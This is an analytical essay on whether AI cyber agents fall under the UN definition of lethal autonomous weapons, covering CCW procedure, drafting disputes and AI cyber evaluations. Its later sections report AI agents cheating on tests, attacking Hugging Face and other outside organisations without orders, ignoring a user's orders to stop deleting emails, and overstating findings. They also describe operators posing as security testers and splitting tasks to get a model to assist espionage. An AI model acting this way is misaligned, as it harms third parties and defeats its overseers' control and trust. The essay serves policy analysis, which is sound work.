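# Whether autonomous cyber capabilities belong in the lethal autonomous weapons debate

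## The two United Nations debates and the terms they use

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening. Since 2014 states have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Separate United Nations talks in New York deal with what states may do to one another through computer networks. Some software can now break into a computer system and cause damage there without a human choosing each step, but delegates in both sets of talks have said little about it.

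Part of the explanation lies in the Geneva treaty itself, whose drafters had mines and firebombs in mind.

### The Convention and its protocols

The CCW is a United Nations treaty from 1980, the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. It deals with weapons that may injure people excessively or strike indiscriminately. The main treaty sets out how states join, when the rules apply and how the parties can add to them. The bans are all in its protocols, each of which covers one type of weapon or one kind of harm.

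The convention has five protocols so far. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and Protocol II restricts landmines and booby traps. Protocol III protects civilians from incendiary weapons, Protocol IV prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently, and Protocol V deals with clearing unexploded munitions. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite Protocol IV because states agreed on it in 1995, before anyone had used such a laser in war.

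A state that joins the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore exist for years without binding Russia or the United States, even if both had allowed its adoption.

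Article 8 of the Convention lets any party propose protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons", but the treaty never defines "conventional". Diplomats generally use the word for anything that is not nuclear, chemical or biological, which leaves open whether a computer program is a weapon at all. Article 1 limits the Convention to armed conflict and occupation. In 2001 the parties extended it to civil wars, for those that accept the amendment. Most known cyber operations take place between states that are not at war, so even a protocol that named hacking software would not cover them.

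### What consensus means in Geneva

CCW meetings decide by consensus. A proposal passes if no party objects, so a single objection is enough to stop it.

Rule 34 in the United Nations *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not mention consensus. It refers delegates to Article 8, under which states adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the Convention in 1980 without a vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) explains that they did so because they could not agree on how to vote, and that this accident then became the precedent. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another procedure. Rosert would keep consensus as the aim and let a two-thirds majority decide when it fails. By contrast, the mandate set out in United Nations (2025) explicitly requires the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE)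 on LAWS, which has handled autonomous weapons since 2017, to work and adopt its report by consensus.

The CCW's practice of deciding by consensus has led states to negotiate important agreements elsewhere. Some parties opposed bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so supporters of the bans negotiated separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. By early 2021, according to Rosert's figures, the mine treaty had 164 parties and the CCW had 125. At a CCW conference in December 2021, opponents blocked an Irish proposal for consultations on incendiary weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) records Ireland's complaint that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states".

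The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch made the opposing case in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing he gave in 2025 as chair of the expert group. He pointed out that the CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. He preferred a slow agreement that includes everyone to a quick one with little support among militarily important states. The argument has some force for cyber operations too, since several of the states with the most advanced drones also run the most capable hacking units. But their membership means that any one of them could keep cyber operations out of the talks.

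### How autonomous weapons got there

Human Rights Watch dates the international debate about autonomous weapons to 2013, when a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The debate began in the UN Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked the Council to support national moratoria on building and acquiring such weapons. Of 26 states, only the United Kingdom said existing law was sufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

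States then took the matter to the CCW. In November 2013 its parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year on "emerging technologies" in this area. The mandate, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, placed the meeting "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". The CCW suited the topic because it already dealt with the law of war and had a procedure for adding new weapons. But the move narrowed the debate, because the Human Rights Council can examine any use of force by a state, in war or in peace, while the CCW covers weapons in armed conflict. The talks were still going in November 2026, when the parties pledged to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

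### Cyber operations and the law of war

A cyber operation uses computer code, or access to a network, to spy on, change or disable a computer system or whatever that system runs. Intrusion and effect are separate parts of an operation. Intrusion means gaining access without permission, for example by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in a program and then moving from the first machine to more valuable ones. The effect is the disruption, damage or loss that the intruder then causes. Espionage normally stops at intrusion and the copying of data. Sabotage often starts with the same intrusion, so a defender who finds an intruder may be unable to tell whether to expect espionage or sabotage.

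States discuss these operations in a separate UN process. It began in 2004 with groups of governmental experts, which are unrelated to the Geneva group despite the name. An Open-ended Working Group followed, and the current forum is the Global Mechanism, a permanent body that states agreed on in July 2025. The process covers how states behave when they use information and communications technologies, in peacetime as well as in war.

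What the two debates have in common is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It covers all means and methods of warfare, including those that use AI, as ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirms; the ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law. Three of its rules come up constantly:

- Distinction: the parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
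- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: those who plan or carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A factory or a power line can qualify if an army depends on it.

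All three rules, as stated here, concern an "attack". Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Most of IHL's detailed duties on targeting apply to attacks in that sense. Dropping a bomb plainly qualifies, copying files does not, and governments disagree about disabling a machine without breaking it. The distinction between intrusion and effect therefore matters legally for cyber operations, because an intrusion that goes no further will rarely count as violence, however many systems the intruder passes through.

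### Automation, autonomy and human control

An automated system gives a fixed response to a trigger its designers specified. An autonomous system chooses among possible actions based on what it encounters, so its operator knows the goal but not necessarily how the system will pursue it. Lord Astor of Hever, then a British defence minister, similarly said in March 2013 that fully autonomous systems make high-level decisions from a complex environment, with results that "might not be fully predictable at a very detailed level".

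Existing weapons do not fit neatly into categories. Ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles fire without a human approving each shot, but they respond to a narrow class of objects, and the crew decides where and for how long to switch them on. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area in search of targets, also strikes without a human approving the specific target. In den Bosch listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the points that still divided delegations in 2025.

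The same gradation exists in software. A worm that copies itself between machines through one known flaw is automated. An AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, reads the result of each action before choosing the next, and may try a method its operator never thought of. An agent can therefore have more latitude in its methods than a Harpy, which picks its target but has only one way of striking it.

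Most of the Geneva debate has been about how much of this latitude humans may give away. The limit is usually called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Article 36, a small British organisation named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 used it in *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy published in April 2013. Talk of human control was already common. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found it in a 2012 US Defense Department directive and a 2010 statement by experts on robot arms control, but credited Article 36 with the full phrase.

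British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence said in a 2011 paper that a drone that fired on the basis of its own sensor data, without asking a human, could be "entirely legal" if its control system properly applied the law. Article 36 replied that a promise of human control excludes almost nothing, because some human always sets some parameters of a mission. For control to be "meaningful", it proposed that the people responsible must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects; that a human must take a positive action to start the attack; and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements would apply to each individual attack, so a machine that carried out a string of attacks, each needing a new assessment of the target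 and context, would fail the test even if a human had launched it.

In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* asked what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. Many states welcomed the idea at the first expert meeting in May 2014. UNIDIR observed that year that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what the human was supposed to control. The term was still vague in 2025, when Robert in den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the group's draft. He asked whether an operator who merely takes a device out of its box has intervened and answered "Probably not", but he did not say what would count as intervention.

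### Two ways to shut down a substation

Suppose two states are at war, and one wants to cut the power to an enemy air base. A military substation supplies the base.

In one version, a commander sends a drone to the area to look for electrical transformers. The drone's software recognises one at the substation and selects it, and the drone destroys it. In the other version, the commander's cyber unit tells an AI agent to cut the power. The agent breaks into a maintenance company's computers, finds a connection to the substation's control system, and opens the circuit breakers. In both versions, the base loses power without a human having approved the particular target or the moment of attack. If the substation also supplies a nearby clinic, the patients there lose power too.

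The cases do differ. The transformer is destroyed, but engineers may be able to close the breakers again within hours. The drone crossed enemy airspace, while the agent crossed the network of a private company that may have no part in the war. The drone's commander knows roughly what its warhead can do, but the agent's commander may not know in advance which machines it will enter.

Delegates in Geneva would recognise the drone as their subject. It matches the draft description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's evolving draft, which starts from a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. They have not treated the agent as part of that subject. The word "lethal" does not fully explain this difference, because the drone in the example may kill nobody, and in den Bosch reported that delegations were still arguing over the distinction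 between lethal and non-lethal systems. Institutional habit explains some of the difference. The ICRC worries about both technologies but lists autonomous weapons and AI in cyber operations as separate concerns. In den Bosch gave a practical reason for the group's narrow mandate: the matter was urgent, and the group had few meeting days a year (ten, under the current mandate). That is a fair reason for a short agenda, but it does not show that the agent raises a lesser problem than the drone.

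Whether the omission is justified depends first on whether the agent is a weapon that selects and engages a target, or something else that happens to have a similar result. It also depends on control. If people must understand, limit and be able to stop the drone's use of force, states need to work out what the same requirement would mean for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps through other people's computers before causing an outage. If the agent does need rules, states also have to choose a forum for them. The CCW includes the major military powers and has a long record on autonomy, but it works by consensus and its rules apply only in armed conflict. The cyber talks also cover peacetime, but they deal with the conduct of states, regardless of the tools states use.

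## What autonomous cyber capabilities are and what they have done

An autonomous cyber capability is software that, once launched, chooses and carries out steps of a cyber operation without a human approving each one. The people running an operation can leave some steps to software and handle others themselves, so it is more useful to ask which decisions they have delegated than whether a tool is autonomous.

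*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an "autonomous cyber weapon" more strictly, as a state-authorised system that selects its own targets from a set and chooses what to do to them, without a person approving each engagement in real time. This definition is ambiguous because a "target" in a network can be an organisation, a machine or one program on a machine. When an officer picks a ministry and lets software choose among its servers, the officer has selected the target organisation, but the software has selected the target machines.

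Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, ask instead how much a person has decided by the time an attack is launched. They imagine three civilian hackers in a war. One has a language model draft an attack script, edits it and runs it by hand. Another has an AI agent propose each step and approves it before it happens. A third gives a goal to a group of agents and takes no further part. The best-documented real case falls between the second and third, with a person approving some steps but not all.

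### Who decides at each stage

The agent in the substation example, which has to cut the power to an air base, starts with reconnaissance. It finds out which organisations have a connection to the substation, what computers they have online and what programs those computers run. In a conventional operation, a person picks the organisation and software scans its machines. In the example, the agent itself picks the maintenance company.

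Next it has to find a flaw. Many flaws are publicly known and have a fix that the owner has not installed, and an ordinary scanner can check for these from a list. Finding a zero-day, a flaw that even the program's maker does not know about, takes research. Until recently, that required a skilled person to decide which part of the program to examine, which odd behaviour to pursue and when to give up.

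Once the operators use the flaw to gain access, they risk discovery, and in peacetime they are probably breaking the law of the country whose systems they are entering. They therefore have good reason to have a person decide whether to take this step.

Moving through the network is harder to supervise because outsiders seldom know its layout in advance. The software finds a password on one machine, tries it on others, maps their connections and selects where to go next. A person can't approve entry to a machine before it has been discovered, so anyone who is to approve each entry must be available throughout the operation, and consulting them each time slows it down.

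The agent must then choose the system to affect. It has to recognise the substation's controls from file names, configuration data and network traffic, and tell them apart from those of, say, a waterworks that the same company maintains. This is the decision in the operation that most resembles a weapon's selection of a target.

Once intruders are inside a network, causing the effect may take a single command, which they need not send immediately. Nayak and colleagues cite Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which intruders kept their access to American infrastructure for at least five years, which is ample time for a human to make the decision. Speed is therefore a much weaker reason to automate the final command than to automate movement through the network.

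### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Sometimes nobody can give a final command, because the target has no connection to the outside. The makers of Stuxnet, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, wanted to damage the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers were not on the internet. Their worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, spread by USB stick and over local networks. On each new computer it looked for a particular kind of Siemens industrial controller, connected to motor drives of particular makes running at unusually high speeds. If the equipment matched, the worm changed the speed of the motors while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Otherwise it left the machinery alone and went on copying itself.

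Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz and did very little harm to them. No human approved each target, but its makers had decided beforehand what counted as a target and what would happen to it. Nayak and colleagues include Stuxnet among their eleven documented cases. This stretches their definition, because the worm followed a plan and had hardly any choice of action. In the terms used for physical weapons, Stuxnet was an automated weapon with an unusually precise trigger.

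NotPetya had no comparable check. In June 2017, attackers whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hid it in an update to an accounting program popular in Ukraine. It then spread on its own, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it collected, and scrambled the data on the machines it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back. The apparent target was Ukraine, but the program also spread through the worldwide networks of companies with a Ukrainian office, such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk. Nayak and colleagues put the damage at about $10 billion across 65 countries.

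So an operation could run far out of its makers' control well before AI agents existed, even with very simple software. An agent might choose its targets better than NotPetya did, because it can read what is on a machine and work out whose it is. But its judgement about a machine that nobody foresaw is much harder to test than the fixed rule in Stuxnet, whose makers could try it in advance on the equipment they expected to find.

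### Early machines and agents

Both worms depended on people to find the flaws they used, but researchers were already trying to automate that work. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a contest in which machines had to find and repair flaws in their own software within seconds while exploiting the same kinds of flaws in their opponents'. UNIDIR, which described the contest in 2017, also relayed an allegation by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden that MonsterMind, a program of the US National Security Agency, might come to strike back automatically at the source of an attack. Snowden feared that a mistake by such a system could start a war.

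Language models made the approach much more general. Saito and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2024 by Fang and colleagues. In the first, the researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to ordinary tools with 91 lines of code and gave it public descriptions of known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws, while GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two standard security scanners exploited none. Fang and colleagues found that the agent's rate fell to 7% without the descriptions. About two months later, they had a planning agent divide the work among specialist agents. Without descriptions, the group exploited some flaws that a single agent could not.

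DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, applied the same skills to defence. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older methods of analysing programs. According to DARPA, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. None of the systems had to enter a network or avoid a defender, so the final provides strong evidence about finding flaws but very little about the later stages of an operation.

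### The espionage campaign of 2025

The later stages appear in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

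The operators built a framework in which one instance of Claude divided an attack into small technical jobs and passed them to other instances. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The system used mostly standard open-source tools. At its peak it made several requests a second, faster than anyone could have typed or read them.

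Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the organisations to attack, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. Between those decisions the model worked alone. In one example it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

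The percentage is a share of the labour, not of the decisions. A person who spends ten minutes deciding whether to break into a government agency has made the most important choice in the operation. Still, the approvals covered less than the list suggests. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the model logged in with stolen credentials, extracted password data and altered the victim's system by creating a hidden account for later use, all before a human reviewed anything. The operator then approved what to take.

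Some security specialists did not believe the figure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* cites Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get models to comply so reliably when those models often refuse or frustrate everyone else. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. It could see how the group used Claude, but little of the group's other activity. The exact percentage therefore rests on one company's reading of its own records, though later tests make the general picture easier to believe.

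### What the tests of 2026 found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "ranges", which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power used in an attempt produced about the same additional progress, and AISI saw no sign of a ceiling. An attacker can therefore make some further progress by spending more on computing power, without waiting for a better model.

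None of the models AISI had tested by early 2026 completed the industrial range. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The same version completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed that range in 3 of 10. Both ranges are small and have no active defenders, and the agent starts with a foothold inside.

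AISI also has a set of narrower tasks, each testing a skill such as taking apart a program without its source code. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, estimated at over eight hours each, on every attempt. The tasks are therefore nearly too easy to measure further improvement, and AISI does not know how quickly reliability would fall on longer ones.

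OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September model, rates Astra "Critical" for cyber security. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's specialists tested this by having Astra attack a browser and an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. The specialists supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.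 The results are impressive, but they cover only two targets, and OpenAI's case for "many" systems also relies on benchmarks.

Irregular, an outside security company, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges against current commercial software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On long, multi-stage operations, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one of the browser challenges Astra solved, the testers had switched off a protective layer that normal users have.

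OpenAI's browser result and Irregular's finding on hardened targets are hard to compare, because neither company names the products or fully describes their configurations. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and a large team of sub-agents. AISI's work suggests that a bigger budget alone can change the outcome.

Other models besides Astra also have strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Such capabilities also spread beyond the leading companies within months. In mid-2026, AISI found that models anyone can download and run performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

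### Breaking in and doing damage

Nearly all of this evidence concerns intrusion rather than destructive effects. Agents have found unknown flaws, entered real organisations, moved between machines and stolen data. The 2025 campaign was espionage, and Anthropic reported no disruption. OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems among the catastrophes its safeguards must prevent, but its published tests do not include an attempt to cause one. The closest thing to a demonstration is AISI's industrial range, a seven-step simulation.

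How much this gap matters depends on the kind of damage. Deleting or scrambling files is easy for anyone with full control of a machine, so strong evidence that an agent can break into machines is fairly good evidence that it could also do what NotPetya did. Irregular found that Astra could make an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that the app only had permission to read. Agents can also destroy data by accident. Saito and colleagues recount a case from February 2026 in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act on its own. The agent lost track of the second instruction, began deleting emails, and ignored repeated orders to stop until the user killed the process.

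Stuxnet's kind of damage is different because its makers had to know how centrifuges fail, which equipment the plant used and what the operators would see on their screens. Much of that knowledge is not on any computer the attacker is likely to enter, and a wrong guess may trip a safety system or do nothing. The substation falls in between because opening a breaker is a normal command, but keeping the power off requires the attacker to anticipate the engineers' response.

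### How reliable the agents are

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the companies themselves. In the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known browser flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model had probably seen some of them in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. The tests closest to whole operations mostly leave out defenders. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%, although Astra had improved greatly at almost everything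 else.

Some of these objections have good answers. OpenAI also ran a version of the browser test using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, while no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. A weakness from 2025 is therefore poor evidence about a model from late 2026. Invented results matter less for intrusion than elsewhere, because software can check a claimed break-in by testing whether the target machine responds. The framework in the 2025 campaign ran such checks itself.

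That reply does not apply to choosing what to damage, because an agent has no quick automatic way to check whether a server also supports a hospital. Easy repeated attempts also help some users more than others. A spy with 30 possible victims may be satisfied with reaching five. A commander who needs to cut power to one base at four in the morning has little use for a method that works three times in ten, especially if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

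Agents can also succeed by doing things nobody asked for. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules of AISI's cyber tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Some of this behaviour has affected outsiders. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody had ordered the attack and it was outside their assigned tasks. Later that month, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. The conditions were permissive, since AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety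 filters, but a military operator would probably want similar ones.

It is not clear that newer models are better in this respect. OpenAI found Astra more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope, but AISI reported in September 2026 that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, as NotPetya did through an accounting program. An agent that took this route to the substation might well cut the power and also compromise every other customer of the maintenance company.

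## Whether cyber capabilities fit the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon

Whether the substation agent counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends mostly on paragraph 25 of the final report of the GGE on LAWS, which gives a working characterisation of such weapons. The group adopted the paragraph on 4 September 2026 after three years of drafting. The characterisation has no legal force, but the group recommended that the parties to the CCW endorse it, and any later negotiations will probably start from it.

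The law professor Aurel Sari analyses the final wording in the EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The wording defines a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be able, without intervention by its operator, to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Three subparagraphs qualify this definition. A deals with targets people have specified in advance, B with uses that kill nobody, and C with later changes to the paragraph.

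The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS does not mention cyber operations. It does not mention drones either, so the omission alone proves little about whether the definition covers cyber capabilities. The individual terms and what delegations wanted from them are better evidence. The UN's automatic transcripts, which are not official records, show delegations arguing over nearly every word.

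### Whether software can be a weapon

The GGE has never defined "weapon". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, collected the definitions that states use for their own forces and found a common core: an object or substance designed or intended to kill, injure or cause physical damage. Code that makes a centrifuge destroy itself causes physical damage, but it is hard to classify code as an object or a substance.

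Australia's definition of a weapon covers any device, "whether tangible or intangible", and treats neutralising an object as equivalent to destroying it. The definition in a handbook for the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard also includes disabling property. Under either definition, an agent that a cyber unit intends to use against a substation can be a weapon even if all the equipment survives, whereas a definition limited to physical damage would exclude it.

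These definitions depend on design or intention, but paragraph 25 depends on capability. Hours before the group adopted the report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters, according to the United Nations transcript. India had proposed the words "designed to", and Ireland had opposed them as a loophole. Intention still matters indirectly, because the combination must include a weapon. A drone with a warhead meets both tests. An AI agent, however, may be able to shut down a power grid even though its maker built it to write and test programs. It has that capability from the start, but under most states' definitions it becomes a weapon only when somebody intends to do harm with it.

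The substation agent is also hard to fit to the military usage of "weapon system", which means a weapon plus whatever it directly needs to work, such as a launcher or a sensor. The agent opens the breakers with the same command the substation's engineers use. Nothing in the operation corresponds to a warhead, so either the whole agent is the weapon or there is no weapon.

### Components in different places

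The November 2024 draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sierra Leone objected that this might exclude systems whose parts are physically separate, according to the United Nations' March transcript, *2nd Meeting* (2025). Later drafts said "functionally integrated", which Mexico valued because it made clear that the parts need not be joined together. Israel considered the phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad. In the final week, in den Bosch replaced it with simpler wording about parts that operate together and said the meaning was the same.

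Sari is not so sure. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the weapon, though it arguably operates together with it. In a network of sensors and launchers, different parts may be used each time, so it may not be possible to say beforehand what the weapon system consists of.

Cyber operations normally combine separate components. The substation agent might rely on a language model in a company's data centre, rented computers that hide where the attack comes from, a free scanning tool and a hacked laptop at the maintenance company. Under the final wording, such an agent can't be excluded just because it is not a single unit. But the wording sets no obvious limit on which components count as part of the weapon system. Under the older wording, one could ask whether the agent would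 still work without a given component. Read literally, the final wording could include even the data centre. Sari points out that such components might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

Some delegations wanted to limit what the text covers. Australia said it did not understand the text as covering systems that merely provide information to a LAWS (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 31 August). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, likewise concluded that the group's draft would not cover AI software that helps people decide what to attack. An agent that maps an enemy network and recommends a server to disable would fall outside the draft for the same reason, provided that a person then carries out the attack.

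### Identifying, selecting and engaging a target

The November 2024 draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target. The final text requires a system to do both. Israel had argued for this change because an ordinary homing missile, which the Geneva talks were not meant to cover, identifies the signal of a target that a human has already chosen.

The ICRC worried that requiring a system to both identify and select targets would exclude too many weapons. It used "identify" for creating a target profile or a list of possible targets, and "select" for matching a particular person or object to that profile. People usually write the profile, so on this reading a weapon could fall outside the characterisation even if it selected every individual target. Subparagraph A was added in December 2025 to fix this. Under that draft, a system still counts when a human operator has set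 the parameters of its targets.

The substation agent fits the ICRC's terms "identify" and "select" better than the drone does, because it does both itself. Someone set the drone's software to look for transformers, but the agent receives only the goal of cutting the power and has to work out which substation matters and which controls to use.

The term "engage" is harder to apply to cyber capabilities. Sari reads it as carrying out an attack, which means directing violence at a person or an object. The United States took a similar view, telling the group that any use of a LAWS will necessarily be an attack under IHL (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 1 September). On this reading, whether a cyber capability that disables a machine without breaking it "engages" a target depends on whether disabling it counts as an attack, which is already disputed.

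This reading of "engage" also means that the computers an agent passes through are not targets. The agent may enter a dozen machines at the maintenance company without engaging any of them. The characterisation therefore covers only the last step, although the agent has the most freedom in the steps before it.

The remaining functional test is the absence of human intervention. The December 2025 draft referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identification, selection and engagement, but the opening sentence that the group adopted lacks those words. An operator who approved only an agent's first break-in could therefore try to argue that a human had intervened. The definition's emphasis on capability weakens that argument. Asking for approval is often just a software setting, and an agent that can run without approval has the relevant capability even while the setting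 is on.

### Targets that a person has specified

In March 2026 the chair added a second sentence to subparagraph A, and the dispute over it lasted into the final week. In the June version, a system falls outside the characterisation when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This was meant to exclude weapons such as a missile fired at one known radar.

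Delegations then disagreed about how to describe groups of targets. Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to choose every member. In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets", by which he meant a group that the personnel themselves had determined, such as a particular formation. Under his wording, a system would still count as a lethal autonomous weapon if the personnel set only a category and the system decided which objects in it to engage. Norway's examples were an enemy vehicle with a given number plate and a convoy of tanks moving down a certain road.

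It is unclear whether a ministry's computer network is more like the convoy or a category, because an officer can point to the network but usually cannot see what is in it. If the officer orders an agent to wipe every server, then under the chair's explanation a human seems to have determined the group, even though no human knows whether one of the servers handles ambulance calls. If the officer lets the agent pick the servers that matter, the agent is choosing within a category and is still covered. Bangladesh's wording would have covered both cases, since a human who does not know the machines cannot have chosen each of them.

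The exclusion could also put the substation agent entirely outside the definition. If the commander names the substation instead of asking for a power cut at the base, a person has determined the target, and the agent would still be excluded no matter how many other companies it breaks into on the way.

Several states were also concerned about time. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates, and Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator had also settled the circumstances of the attack. In den Bosch proposed adding "the moment of engagement" because of weapons that lie dormant for long periods. Israel replied that a human who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgement. China pointed out that weapons set off passively date back to the First World War, and that their users never know the exact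 moment of engagement.

Ireland's argument is especially strong for software. Intruders may leave code in a network for years before anyone uses it, and in that time the network's owner can replace machines or change what they do without outsiders seeing any difference. A substation that supplied only an air base when an officer chose it as a target may supply a hospital by the time the code runs.

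### Loss of life

The longest dispute was over the word "lethal". The ICRC and Sierra Leone wanted to delete it, because IHL also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. Israel wanted to keep it because the group's mandate was about lethal systems, and feared that including non-lethal force would draw the talks into areas such as policing.

The chair looked for a compromise in 2025. One version, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death and added that a LAWS is still a LAWS when its use kills no one. The definition was later dropped, but the addition became subparagraph B. Under the December 2025 draft of B, a system may count as a LAWS even if its use only injures people or damages or destroys objects.

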